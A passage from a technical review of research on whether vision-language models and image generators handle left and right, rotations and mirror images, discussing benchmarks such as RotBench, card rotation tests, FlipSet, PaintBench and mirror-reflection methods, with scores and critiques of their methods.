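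The proofs do not fully explain CLIP's failure. CLIP turns the whole caption into one vector, which changes when the nouns swap places, so its score could in principle reflect direction, but it doesn't do so reliably. The new method also supplies part of the answer, because each patch's position in the grid and the meaning of "left" are built into it. Its success shows that the patch vectors identify what is at each place, but not that they encode direction. The method fails when the encoder cannot locate the objects. On the What'sUp photographs with tables and chairs, where guessing gets 25%, it scored 31.6% with CLIP and 74.3% with SigLIP2.

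A VLM's score also depends on how its answer is read out. On the left-right questions where CLIP scored 49.6%, Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, scored 74.8% when Li and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers, and 89.7% when it answered in chat.

### Missing information or unused information?

To say which of two objects is to the left of the other, a model needs their locations and has to track which object the question is about. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) separated these steps by activation patching on pictures of two objects. Restoring the original activations for the image patches did the most to recover the original answer when the objects had been swapped in the picture, while restoring those for the question's words did the most when the objects had been swapped in the question. A model could therefore have both locations right and still attach the relation to the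 wrong object.

This could explain many of the errors in which a model gives the same relation whichever object the question is about. Cui and colleagues report that such cases make up 64–93% of left-right and up-down errors, depending on the model and the type of question. A model may confuse the objects, fail to find them, or ignore one of them. If the cup and the plate are both in the left half of the picture, a model that considers only the object it is asked about will answer "left" for each. Some errors also come from a model's habit of giving a certain answer regardless of the picture. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 93.2% of the wrong left-right answers matched the model's answer to a blank picture, compared with 62.5% of the correct ones.

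An experiment that swapped parts between two models suggests that the sense of left and right comes from the language model. SpatialLadder is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra training in spatial reasoning, which raised its accuracy on CV-Bench's questions about spatial relations from 76.1% to 84.1%. Cui and colleagues combined SpatialLadder's language model with the original encoder and got 85.3%, so the original encoder already supplied enough information for the whole improvement. SpatialLadder's encoder with the original language model scored 72.0%, lower than the original model. However, this is only one model, and the second combination may have scored low partly because its parts no longer worked well together.

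In other models the error arises earlier. Kang and colleagues examined wrong answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2 11B and found that the spatial IDs tended to be wrong too, so the language model had apparently processed the wrong locations correctly. Blurring parts of the pictures showed that LLaVA's wrong answers depended unusually little on the objects in question, which suggests that its encoder had not detected them. Llama showed no such difference, so its errors more likely arose as information passed from the patches to the words.

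For viewer-centred questions about two objects, the encoders of the open models in these studies generally keep left-right information, mainly through the position code. Most of the evidence suggests that the remaining errors come from finding the objects, attaching each location to the right word, or turning the result into an answer. It is still unclear whether this also holds for the left hand of a person facing the camera. Cui and colleagues tested only the viewer's point of view. *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?* included a task with two views of the same scene, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B got only 27% of the questions right with the position code intact, so it had little ability to lose when the column numbers were removed (it then got 35%).

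## Can models tell a mirror image from a rotated copy?

The left-right tests described so far used upright photographs. If a photograph lies on its side, a model has to find the top of the scene before it can determine which way the picture is turned. Leading VLMs from 2025 usually identify upside-down photographs correctly, but they often confuse clockwise and anticlockwise quarter turns. In a related test, models must sort drawings of an unfamiliar shape into rotated copies and mirror images. Psychologists call this a mental rotation task because people seem to solve it by turning one shape in their mind. Older VLMs did no better than chance on one such test, while a few models from 2026 clearly beat chance on another.

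### Which way up is the photograph?

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) turned photographs anticlockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees (the last is the same as a quarter turn clockwise) and asked VLMs which angle they saw. They cropped the photographs to squares so that the frame's shape would not reveal the rotation, and shuffled the answer letters for each question. They left out pictures that look much the same any way up, such as a simple tabletop seen from directly above.

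The main set has 300 photographs. A smaller set of 50, including 25 from the main set, contains only pictures whose orientation an annotator found less obvious. Three people still got 97% to 99% of these right at every angle. Niu and colleagues had discarded only two pictures because people got them wrong, so discarding them hardly inflates the human scores.

| | Photographs | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
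|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | 99% | 69% | 93% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 300 | 99% | 51% | 5% | 9% |
| People | 50 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 50 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50 | 96% | 38% | 48% | 30% |

A high score on upright photographs doesn't by itself show that a model can detect rotation, because a model that always answers "0 degrees" gets all of them right. Molmo-7B, a small open model, scored 100% on upright photographs and 0% at the other three angles. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also recognised almost none of the upside-down photographs, but most of the larger models recognised them well.

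We need to add the 90-degree and 270-degree scores to interpret the results for sideways photographs. If a model can detect that a photograph is on its side but can't tell which way it was turned, its two scores will add up to about 100% at most, however its guesses are split between the two answers. The scores add up to 88% for GPT-4o, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 93% for o3 and exactly 100% for GPT-5. So GPT-4o's 69% at 90 degrees mostly reflects a tendency to answer "90" and is not evidence that it recognises anticlockwise turns.

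Niu and colleagues suggest that the models may have a perceptual bias towards anticlockwise turns, but one of their own checks points to a preference for particular numbers instead. When the question used anticlockwise degrees, GPT-4o scored 65% at 90 degrees and 21% at 270. On the same 50 photographs, it scored 66% and 20% when the question used clockwise degrees, which swapped the turns that the two numbers stood for. GPT-4o therefore did much better on photographs turned a quarter clockwise when the right answer was "90" than when it was "270". Qwen2.5-VL-7B and o3 showed the same pattern, though o3 favoured 270.

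Niu and colleagues also told some models that the picture was on its side and asked only whether it had been turned clockwise or anticlockwise. GPT-4o answered "anticlockwise" for 248 of the 300 anticlockwise turns and 259 of the 300 clockwise ones, so it could not tell them apart. GPT-5 did much better on the smaller set, answering 78 of 100 correctly. It must therefore have some ability to tell the direction of a turn, which isn't apparent from its scores of 41% and 59% in the main test.

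Niu and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-5 often misidentifies sideways pictures as upright or upside down. Its scores are consistent with this: it averaged 50% on sideways pictures in the main test. If it gets the direction right for 78% of the pictures it identifies as sideways, it must have identified about 64% of the sideways pictures correctly as sideways.

One of GPT-4o's written answers shows a different kind of mistake, which concerns the geometry of turning. A photograph of buildings had been turned a quarter clockwise, so the sky was on the right. GPT-4o located the sky correctly but wrote that an anticlockwise quarter turn would put it there, when such a turn puts it on the left. The same answer also treated 90 degrees anticlockwise and 270 degrees clockwise as different turns. We can't tell from one example how common such mistakes are, but asking for step-by-step reasoning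 did not generally solve the problem. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at 90 degrees from 63% to 88% but lowered it at 270 degrees from 19% to 3%.

The models did even worse at angles other than quarter turns. When Niu and colleagues turned each photograph by a random angle and asked for the number of degrees, GPT-4o's average error was 61 degrees and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's was 89, compared with 90 for random guessing. GPT-4o chose the correct one of four angle ranges 38% of the time, compared with an average of 70% for the four exact turns. This may be partly because slight tilts to the left and right belong to different ranges, so the model has to know the direction even when the picture is nearly upright.

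### Fine-tuning and voting

Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 photographs from MS COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Its accuracy on upside-down photographs rose from 5% to about 80%. At 90 and 270 degrees, accuracy rose and fell throughout training, and whatever the model gained at one angle it lost at the other.

Niu and colleagues think training may have moved back and forth between two local optima, settings of the weights that no small change improves. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to detect when a picture lay on its side but found no usable cue to which way it had been turned, so each round of training only shifted its preference between the two answers. Training made only two passes through the data and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so longer or more extensive training might have worked.

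The model may also fail because it doesn't connect the phrase "90 degrees anticlockwise" with the correct turn. To test this, Niu and colleagues put labelled examples in the prompt. With 40 example images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at 270 degrees fell from 9% to 6%. This is some evidence that vocabulary is not the whole problem, although a small model may be bad at learning from so many images at once.

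A voting method gave far better results without any training. It makes four copies of the photograph, turned by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and asks the model for the angle of each copy separately. Subtracting the further turn from each answer gives four estimates of the original angle, and the method picks the most common one. Suppose the photograph is turned by 270 degrees, and the model recognises upright and upside-down pictures but labels every sideways picture "90". The four estimates are then 90, 270, 270 and 270, so the method picks the correct angle.

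| Further turn | Actual angle of the copy | Model's answer | Answer minus further turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 270° | 90° | 90° |
| 90° | 0° | 0° | 270° |
| 180° | 90° | 90° | 270° |
| 270° | 180° | 180° | 270° |

The correct angle wins by three votes to one, even though this model cannot tell the two sideways positions apart. With voting, GPT-4o scored between 80% and 88% at every angle, and its accuracy at 270 degrees rose from 21% to 86%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which doesn't reliably recognise upside-down pictures, scored between 52% and 56%. The method takes four times as much computation and works only with a short list of possible angles. The results are also poor evidence that the model understands rotation, because ordinary arithmetic outside the model keeps track of the turns.

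Niu and colleagues also tried leaving that arithmetic to the models. They put the four copies in one picture and told the model to find the most familiar-looking one and work back from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores rose to 71% at 90 degrees and 74% at 270, well above what it would get by guessing the direction. This did not work for every model; o3 scored 75% at 270 degrees but only 31% at 90. The published prompt labels two differently turned copies as 270 degrees, which may have misled the models if they received this wording.

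### A quarter turn is a left-right question

Sideways photographs may be so much harder than upside-down ones because a model has to tell left from right to distinguish the two sideways turns. This is a conjecture, and Niu and colleagues do not propose it. Turning a landscape photograph a quarter anticlockwise puts the sky on the left, while turning it a quarter clockwise puts the sky on the right. A model can distinguish an upright photograph from an upside-down one by telling up from down.

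To state this exactly, let R be a quarter turn anticlockwise and M a left-right reflection. Turning a picture anticlockwise and then mirroring it moves each point in two steps:

(x, y) → (−y, x) → (y, x).

Mirroring it and then turning it clockwise gives the same result:

(x, y) → (−x, y) → (y, x).

Turning an image a quarter turn anticlockwise (R) and then mirroring it (M) gives the same result as mirroring it first and then turning it a quarter turn clockwise (R⁻¹), so MR = R⁻¹M. For a half turn, clockwise and anticlockwise give the same result, so MR² = R²M.

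Now imagine an encoder f that is completely blind to mirror reversal, so that f(Mx) = f(x) for every picture x. Then

f(Rx) = f(MRx) = f(R⁻¹Mx).

The encoder gives the same output for a photograph turned anticlockwise and for the mirrored photograph turned clockwise. Any model that relies on this output has to give both the same answer, though the right answers are 90 and 270 degrees. If a test included the mirror image of every photograph, the model could average at most 50% on the sideways images. Real tests don't include the mirror images, but most mirrored photographs look as natural as the originals, so the model would have little other basis for choosing between the two answers. For a half turn, f(R²x) = f(R²Mx), but the right answer is 180 degrees in both cases, so mirror blindness does no harm.

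This argument fits the results for GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored much higher on upside-down photographs than on sideways ones. It also fits the fine-tuning run, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to recognise upside-down photographs but not the direction of a quarter turn.

However, the encoders do preserve some information about mirror reversal. Cui and colleagues showed that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets left-right information from its encoder, mainly through the column code. The strict version of the argument is therefore false for this model, the same one that Niu and colleagues fine-tuned. GPT-5's 78% on the direct question is also evidence against it.

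A weaker version could still be right. A model might receive information about left and right but not use it to name a turn, and so behave as if it were mirror-blind. GPT-4o's answer about the buildings, for example, put the sky on the correct side but still named the wrong turn. Ordinary training may give models little practice at naming turns, because people rarely publish sideways photographs with captions that state the direction of the turn.

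Another possibility is that the models partly describe how a scene normally looks instead of how it is oriented in the picture. Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list the relations between objects in each photograph and told it to interpret the image literally. A quarter turn changes "above" to "left of" or "right of", yet about a third of the relations were the same for the upright photograph and a sideways copy. Only 16% were the same for the upright photograph and the upside-down copy. GPT-4o therefore seems to have treated many sideways scenes as if they were upright.

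Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking a model which side of a sideways photograph a standing person's head is on, and then which way the same photograph is turned. If the model located the head correctly but named the wrong turn, the problem would lie in relating the head's position to a direction of rotation rather than in detecting that position.

### Turned shapes among mirrored ones

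Unlike photographs, invented shapes have no usual way up. A model has to compare the arrangement of a shape's parts to recognise a rotated copy, and it has to detect the difference in handedness to reject the mirror image.

In *Mind the Gap*, Stogiannidis, McDonagh and Tsaftaris (2025) built five shapes out of cubes and asked VLMs to find the rotated copy of a given shape. In the hard version, the model chose among four candidates: the rotated copy, two rotated mirror images and another randomly chosen object. The easy version had coloured shapes, a background grid and only three candidates, because it included one mirror image instead of two.

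| | Lowest model | Highest model | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard version | 20.0% | 29.5% | 25.0% |
| Easy version | 27.0% | 36.0% | 33.3% |

Each version has 200 questions, so a model that guesses at random will typically score about 3 points above or below the expected score. If all the models had guessed, we would expect roughly the spread in the table. On the hard version, GPT-4o scored 20.0% and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 20.5%.

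The models apparently failed to recognise that even the unrelated object was a different shape, so their trouble is not limited to mirror images. A model that could reject the unrelated object but not the mirror images would be right a third of the time on the hard version and half the time on the easy one, and no model reached either score. Several of the same models did well on questions about how objects in ordinary photographs relate to each other, where InternVL2.5-26B scored 71%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

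The best recent evidence comes from the card rotations test, which psychologists have used for decades. Each item shows an irregular flat shape and eight more drawings of it, and the test-taker decides whether each drawing shows the shape only rotated or also flipped over. Yuan, Liu and colleagues gave this test to 39 VLMs in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025), and an updated edition of their study includes models up to GPT-5.5, from April 2026. A model gets credit for an item only if all eight judgements are right, which random guessing would achieve for one item in 256, or 0.39%.

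If errors on a card are independent, we can also estimate the accuracy of single judgements. A model that gets each judgement right with probability p gets all eight right with probability p⁸, so a score of 50% corresponds to p = 0.5^(1/8), or about 92%.

| | All eight judgements right | Implied accuracy per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| People | 83.3% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30% | 86% |
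| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15% | 79% |
| Random guessing | 0.39% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 can tell many rotated cards from mirrored ones. OpenAI's models made most of this progress within months. GPT-5.1 got one of the 20 cards right, and GPT-5.2 got none. Yuan and colleagues tested the models without external tools, so GPT-5.5 did not get its score by running image-processing code.

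Training on the test's cards probably doesn't explain the result, although the test is old enough that they could have been in the training data. GPT-5.5 still got 40% of newly generated cards of similar difficulty completely right. It scored 60% on easier cards and 25% on harder ones. A model that reliably applied the geometric rule should lose less accuracy as the cards get harder, although it could also misperceive the outline more often on harder cards.

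Thirty of the 39 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, got no card completely right. These scores may understate the models' ability. A model that got 70% of the single judgements right would get only about 6% of cards completely right, and it would score zero on a set of 20 cards about three times in ten. The strict scoring identifies strong models well, but it cannot distinguish moderate ability from guessing.

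Yuan and colleagues also used a cube comparisons test, where the task is to judge whether two drawings could show the same lettered cube from different sides. GPT-5.2 scored 61.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.5% and GPT-5.5 57.1%, while people scored 98.3%. Each question appears in four forms, such as "A matches B" and "B differs from A", and a model must get all four right. Yuan and colleagues give the chance level as 6.25%, which assumes four separate guesses. But a model that guesses once and then answers all four forms consistently would be right half the time, and the best scores are only a little above that.

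Some tests with "mental rotation" in their name don't involve mirror images. *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) showed models stacks of boxes or cans and had them identify which visible objects would be hidden if the stack turned by 90 or 180 degrees. This task tests whether a model can imagine a view from another side, but not whether it can reject a mirrored copy. The results for 90 degrees depend heavily on the answer format.

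| | Choose one of five pictures | Write the number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 46.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.7% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.8% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.3% | 25.7% |
| Random choice | 20.0% | – |

People score far above the models when they choose among pictures, but only 6 points above Claude Opus 4.6 when they write a number. Rim and colleagues therefore treat the written version as a secondary measure. It probably also rewards guessing a common number, since Qwen2.5-VL-3B got a quarter of the written answers right but did no better than chance with pictures. The picture version is better evidence of whether a model can imagine a rotation, and GPT-5.4 scored barely above chance on it.

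### What someone sees from the other side

Other tests require a model to work out how something looks to an observer elsewhere in the scene. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) photographed a toy monkey sitting behind a card with a short string on it, such as "81", and asked 103 VLMs what the monkey sees on the card. Their benchmark, FlipSet, has 28 strings with four answer options each. The models had 1 to 90 billion parameters, and the families listed do not include GPT, Gemini or Claude.

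The average score was 9.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 33.9%. In 75.9% of cases the models gave the string as it appears to the camera, which Wang and colleagues call an egocentric bias.

The answer key makes the low scores hard to interpret. It rotates the string by 180 degrees, so "d" becomes "p". This is correct for a card lying flat on a table and read from the opposite side, but the card in FlipSet stands upright with the monkey behind it. The monkey would see a mirror image, in which "d" becomes "b", if the print showed through the card, and only the blank back if the card were opaque. In one published example, a model's reasoning gave "p" as the view of "q" from the other side. This is correct for a mirror image, but the key marks it wrong because a half turn makes "q" into "b".

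The doubtful answer key can't explain most of the failures. Wang and colleagues put 8.3% of answers in a category for options that look similar to the correct one, including the "p" in this example. Even if we counted all of those as correct, the average would be about 17%, still below chance. The models mostly repeated the string on the front of the card, which is wrong for nearly all the strings whether the right operation is a half turn or a reflection.

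Wang and colleagues also tested 24 of the models on the separate skills. The models recognised 90.4% of the time that the monkey sees something different. When asked only to turn the string, with no monkey involved, they averaged 26.1%, against a chance level of 25%. Wang and colleagues describe this as above chance in their abstract but near chance in their conclusion. "Near chance" describes the average better, since the 1.1-point difference is less than the value of a single string out of 28. But individual models differed widely. InternVL2.5-38B scored 51.4% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 50.5%, about twice chance, while the LLaVA-OneVision models averaged 21.8%.

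Both of the better models did worse when the question involved the monkey. InternVL2.5-38B fell from 51.4% to 31.0%, although it always recognised that the monkey's view was different. Wang and colleagues conclude that such models have the two skills but can't combine them. Part of the gap could instead come from the answer key, because a model that correctly worked out how print looks from behind would choose the mirrored string and be marked wrong. Testing the models with the card laid flat, so that a half turn was the right answer, would show how much.

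### What the encoders' layers contain

When a VLM confuses a rotated shape with a mirrored one, its answer doesn't show whether the encoder failed to record the difference or the language model failed to use it. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) tested encoders on their own in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*. They compared CLIP, DINOv2, its successor DINOv3 and a vision transformer trained on category labels, each in three sizes.

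For every type of picture, they made 20,000 pairs. In half of the pairs, the two pictures showed the same object or scene from different angles, and in the other half, one of the two was also mirrored. They ran both pictures through the encoder, averaged each picture's patch vectors at each layer, and trained a small classifier to tell from the two averages whether one picture was mirrored. Since the encoder's weights stayed fixed, a score above the 50% expected from guessing means that the layer already contained usable information about handedness.

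On the simplest block shapes, which differed only by a turn about the vertical axis, every family of encoders did better than chance at some layer. An encoder completely blind to mirror reversal would produce the same mixture of outputs for turned pairs as for mirrored ones, so it could not have beaten chance. This is further evidence against the strict version of the quarter-turn argument.

Accuracy fell as the rotations became larger or less restricted. When the two views could also differ in height, only the largest DINOv3 model could solve the task, and only in one or two of its layers. For unrestricted rotations in three dimensions, 11 of the 12 encoders failed, so the paper's title overstates what the models can do.

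The encoders also did well on written words and strings of letters, but these results are weaker evidence of mental rotation. Ordinary letters have a familiar handedness, so a classifier can detect a backwards "R" without comparing it with anything. Mason and colleagues included an invented alphabet, but the same symbols recur throughout the 20,000 pairs, so the classifier can learn each one's normal form. The block shapes are a better test because they vary from pair to pair and have no standard form to memorise.

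In most of the encoders, the information was strongest in the middle layers and faded towards the end. A plausible cause is the left-right flipping of training pictures, which trains the final layers to discard handedness. Mason and colleagues report that the label-trained transformer, which did poorly, was trained this way. But DINOv3 was also trained with flips and kept more of the information in its final layers than most of the others, so flipping alone does not remove it.

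The middle layers also encoded the angle. When Mason and colleagues turned one block shape through a full circle, the outputs of layer 16 in the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models traced a smooth loop, with neighbouring angles next to each other. Layer 3 showed no such pattern. The loop is the kind of equivariance that a mental rotation task needs, though Mason and colleagues show it only for a simple turn.

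These results make it less likely that VLMs fail at mental rotation only because their encoders don't encode the difference between a mirror image and a rotated copy. A VLM could still lose the information if its projector reads only a late layer, where the signal is often weaker. It could also receive the information but never learn to compare two shapes, which Mason and colleagues' classifier was trained to do on thousands of labelled examples. Running the same layer-by-layer test on a VLM's own encoder, projector and language model would show where the signal disappears.

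## Can image generators turn or mirror an object without changing it?

A VLM that mistakes a mirrored shape for a rotated one only gives a wrong answer. An image generator has to draw the rotated or mirrored object, so it can also bend an edge, lose a part or repaint the background. In a 2026 test with flat shapes, the best generator scored 13.2% on rotations and 9.1% on reflections. A generator could score this low even if it drew every shape perfectly, so these scores don't establish that generators deform the objects they turn.

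### One correct picture

Most tests of image editing rely on people or another model to judge whether the result looks right. *PAINTBENCH Deterministic Evaluation of Precise Visual Editing* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) instead uses edits that have exactly one correct result. PaintBench has 1,920 computer-made pictures of simple coloured shapes, such as hearts, arrows and crosses, with 96 for each of 20 operations. For example, a model might have to rotate a triangle by a given angle about one of its corners, or reflect it in a line through two named points.

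A program draws the correct picture and compares the model's output with it pixel by pixel. Let E be the number of pixels that should change, C the number of those that the model got right, and W the number of pixels that should have stayed the same but did not. Then

score = C / (E + W).

A pixel counts as right if its colour is close enough to the correct one. Xu and colleagues measure the difference on a scale where people can't see a difference of 1 or less, while anything above 10 looks like a distinct colour. They calculate the score at each whole-number tolerance from 0 to 10 and average the eleven results. An edit with perfect geometry but every colour off by 2.5 would fail at tolerances 0, 1 and 2 and pass at the other eight, scoring 8/11, or 73%.

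OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 were the strongest of the eleven image editors tested. The table shows their scores and splits GPT-Image-2's accuracy into its two parts.

| | GPT-Image-2 score | Nano Banana 2 score | GPT-Image-2, pixels that should change | GPT-Image-2, pixels that should stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a shape | 50.6% | 45.8% | 75% | 78% |
| Translation (shift) | 17.5% | 12.3% | 41% | 70% |
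| Rotation | 13.2% | 7.6% | 44% | 71% |
| Reflection | 9.1% | 4.4% | 30% | 72% |
| Scaling | 7.8% | 3.0% | 37% | 73% |
| Shearing (slanting) | 7.8% | 3.1% | 35% | 74% |

GPT-Image-2 scored highest of the eleven models on every operation in the table. The best open model overall, Qwen-Image-Edit, scored 5.5% on rotation and 3.0% on reflection.

Xu and colleagues describe four common failures, which they recognise by how accuracy changes as the colour tolerance rises. In colour imprecision, the model makes the right edit in slightly wrong colours, so accuracy starts near zero and climbs steeply. In execution omission, the model doesn't attempt the edit, so the pixels that should change stay wrong at every tolerance while the rest of the picture is mostly right. In structural catastrophe, the output resembles neither the original nor the correct picture, and all the measures stay near zero.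 In structural imprecision, the model attempts the right edit in roughly the right place but doesn't align it correctly, so accuracy levels off at a moderate value.

Structural imprecision is the failure most relevant to shape preservation, but the category includes both a perfectly formed heart in slightly the wrong place and a deformed heart in the right place.

### Does a low score mean a deformed shape?

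A small error in position lowers the score only slightly if the shape is large. Suppose a model should move a square 100 pixels wide by 150 pixels but moves it by only 140. The edit should change 20,000 pixels, half where the square was and half where it should go. The model gets 19,000 of them right and wrongly paints a strip of 1,000 other pixels, so it scores 19,000 / (20,000 + 1,000), or about 90%.

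Changes elsewhere in the picture lower the score much more. Suppose the model makes the same edit perfectly, but the colour drifts in 5% of the other pixels on a 1,024 by 1,024 canvas. That adds about 51,400 wrong pixels, and the score falls to 20,000 / 71,400, or 28%. This much drift is realistic. When reflecting shapes in an earlier version of the test, with a tolerance of 5, Nano Banana 2 altered 5% of the pixels it should have left unchanged.

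This problem gets worse as edits get smaller. GPT-Image-2 averaged 1.7% on edits that should change fewer than 32 × 32 pixels, compared with 24.1% on those of at least 256 × 256. In a companion test with charts, FLUX.1 Kontext, an open editor, got 86% of the relevant pixels right when removing a stray point from a scatter plot, but scored only 0.7%. GPT-Image-2 also scored 11.3 points lower on the most crowded scenes, most of which had 60 shapes instead of three, but size may explain part of that drop because the program draws shapes smaller when there are more of them.

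Comparisons between operations are more informative than the totals. GPT-Image-2 preserved 70% to 78% of the background in every operation in the table, so drift alone can't explain why it scored so much higher on removing shapes than on moving them. The size of the edit doesn't explain the gap either, because moving a shape to a separate place changes twice as many pixels as removing it, so the same amount of drift should lower the score less.

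GPT-Image-2's accuracy on the pixels that should change shows that it drew little of the moved shape correctly. A translation, rotation or reflection keeps the shape's area the same, so half of these pixels lie where the shape was and half where it should go. A model that deleted the shape and drew nothing would get 50% of them right. GPT-Image-2 gets about 75% right when asked to remove a shape, so it should get about 38% by deletion alone. Its accuracy was only slightly higher on translations (41%) and rotations (44%), and lower on reflections (30%).

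This is strong evidence that the new shape often did not cover the right pixels, but the cause is unclear. The model may have drawn a perfect shape in the wrong place, drawn a deformed one, or left the original where it was. An average could also combine a few perfect edits with many complete failures. To measure deformation directly, researchers could cut out the redrawn shape, move and turn it until it fits the original as closely as possible, and measure the remaining difference.

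The test is even less informative about handedness, which hearts, arrows, stars and most of the other shapes lack because they have a line of symmetry. A model can therefore get the right picture without distinguishing a reflection from a rotation.

Planning the edit in words first helped with rotation but not with reflection. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Thinking write out a solution, then gave it to Nano Banana 2 with the original instruction. On an earlier version of the test, accuracy on the pixels that should change rose from 49.6% to 58.2% for rotation but was almost unchanged for reflection, at 21.5% before and 21.3% after. The written solutions for reflection may have been wrong, or the generator may have been unable to follow them.

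Xu and colleagues excluded models that edit by writing code or calling other software, because they wanted to test models that produce the pixels themselves. A program can apply these transformations exactly. A model that writes the program still has to identify the right shape and line, but it can't deform the shape by redrawing it. PaintBench's low scores therefore don't apply to an assistant that can use code.

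### Turning an object in a photograph

Rotating a photographed object in depth is harder because the new picture has to include surfaces that the original doesn't show. If a user turns a chair by 120 degrees, for example, an editor can keep the visible parts the same, but it has to fill in the rest without a reference.

*GeoEdit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why diffusion models do this badly. The usual editors work on the flat image and have no representation of the object's position in space, so they distort its perspective. They also tend to leave traces of the object in its old place. The model also has to meet two opposing demands, keeping the object's form fixed while inventing whatever was behind it.

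GeoEdit rotates the object outside the generator. It estimates the positions of the visible surfaces in three dimensions and uses a second model to fill in the object's hidden sides. It then rotates the completed object with ordinary geometry, draws a rough picture of the result, and uses a video generator to make the picture look realistic.

Although the rotation is exact, the final shape may not be, because the hidden sides are guesses and the generator redraws the object. GeoEdit forces the object to match the rough picture only during the first 7 of 47 denoising steps, because longer control would preserve the picture's crude textures. After that, a depth map still guides the shape, but the generator can change the details. The GeoEdit paper reports better geometric accuracy than other editors on a test of 200 image pairs, 80 of which involve rotating an object. Each edit takes about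 18 minutes on a single data-centre graphics processor.

### Drawing what a mirror shows

VLMs often misjudge where objects seen in a mirror really are. Generators have the reverse problem of working out what a mirror in the picture should show. For a flat mirror, the geometry is simple. If q is any point on the mirror and n is a vector of length 1 at right angles to its surface, the reflection of a point p appears at

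p′ = p − 2[(p − q)·n]n.

If a mirror hangs 5 metres in front of a camera and a vase stands between them, 3 metres from the camera, the reflected vase appears 7 metres away. The front of the vase faces the camera, so its back appears in the mirror. A generator that pastes a copy of the visible vase into the mirror therefore shows the wrong side, even if the copy looks convincing.

Dhiman, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Reflecting Reality*, found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 and several models that fill in missing parts of pictures did not produce consistent reflections. They suspected that the models had seen too few good examples. The existing mirror datasets they list held only about 32,000 real photographs in total, and most of these datasets were meant for training models to find mirrors, not to draw reflections. They therefore rendered 198,204 pictures of 66,068 3D objects in front of mirrors,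 showing each object from three viewpoints.

MirrorFusion, which was trained on these pictures, fills in a blank mirror using the rest of the scene and a depth map. Training on the same pictures without depth maps did not prevent shape errors in a similar model, which drew a misshapen baseball and a lopsided chair in the published examples.

MirrorFusion still had trouble with objects at unfamiliar angles and scenes with several objects. In *Mirror Verse*, Dhiman, Shah and Babu (2025) show it reflecting a slightly turned chair as if someone had cut out the visible chair and pasted it onto the mirror. For MirrorFusion 2.0, they varied the objects' positions and angles more widely and added scenes with two objects. They trained the model first on single objects, then on pairs, and finally on real photographs. Their examples show more accurate reflections, including the correct angle for the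 chair.

A later comparison on real photographs was less favourable. Basson, Vainer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fill My Mirror* that reflections are hard to learn from appearance alone, because what a mirror shows depends on the whole scene and the viewpoint. They show that moving the viewpoint by 5 degrees hardly changes how a brick wall looks but greatly changes what appears in a mirror.

Their method estimates the scene's 3D shape from the photograph, reflects the scene across the mirror's surface using the formula above, and draws what the camera would see. An image generator then fills in the parts that the photograph doesn't determine and corrects some of the errors. The method requires no extra training.

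Basson and colleagues tested it on 50 real photographs. They scored only the parts of each mirror that seemed to reflect something visible elsewhere in the photograph, because the other parts could plausibly show many different things. They report the match as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which can be converted into a typical error as a share of the full brightness range.

| | Signal-to-noise ratio | Implied typical error |
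|---|---|---|
| MirrorFusion 2.0 | 10.12 dB | 31% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 10.16 dB | 31% |
| FLUX.1 Fill | 13.72 dB | 21% |
| *Fill My Mirror* | 14.64 dB | 19% |

MirrorFusion 2.0 and Qwen-Image-Edit sometimes left the mirror unfilled, so some of their error may come from this simpler failure rather than from bad geometry. MirrorFusion 2.0 also did worse than FLUX.1 Fill, which has no special training on mirrors. Basson and colleagues suggest that MirrorFusion 2.0 had overfitted to its artificial training scenes.

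Their own method is only slightly better than FLUX.1 Fill on real photographs, apparently because it estimates the scene's shape poorly. On artificial scenes, where they could supply the exact shape, the ratio rose from 16.35 to 21.92 dB, which cuts the typical error from about 15% to 8%. A program can easily apply the rule for reflection once it has the correct 3D positions, but getting those positions from one photograph is still difficult.

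The method also can't recover the hidden side of an object, so the reflection can have gaps where that side should block the view. In one example, a door showed through a bathrobe until the generator corrected it. The method copies highlights from the visible scene, although these should change with the viewpoint. It does not handle curved mirrors, several mirrors or reflections in windows.

Common measures of image quality can miss errors in reflections. On the artificial scenes, every method scored 0.27 on how well the picture matched its text description. Comparing outlines of the reflected object is a better check, but Basson and colleagues point out that two reflections can have similar outlines while showing the object from different sides.

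### Does an object keep its form as a video turns it?

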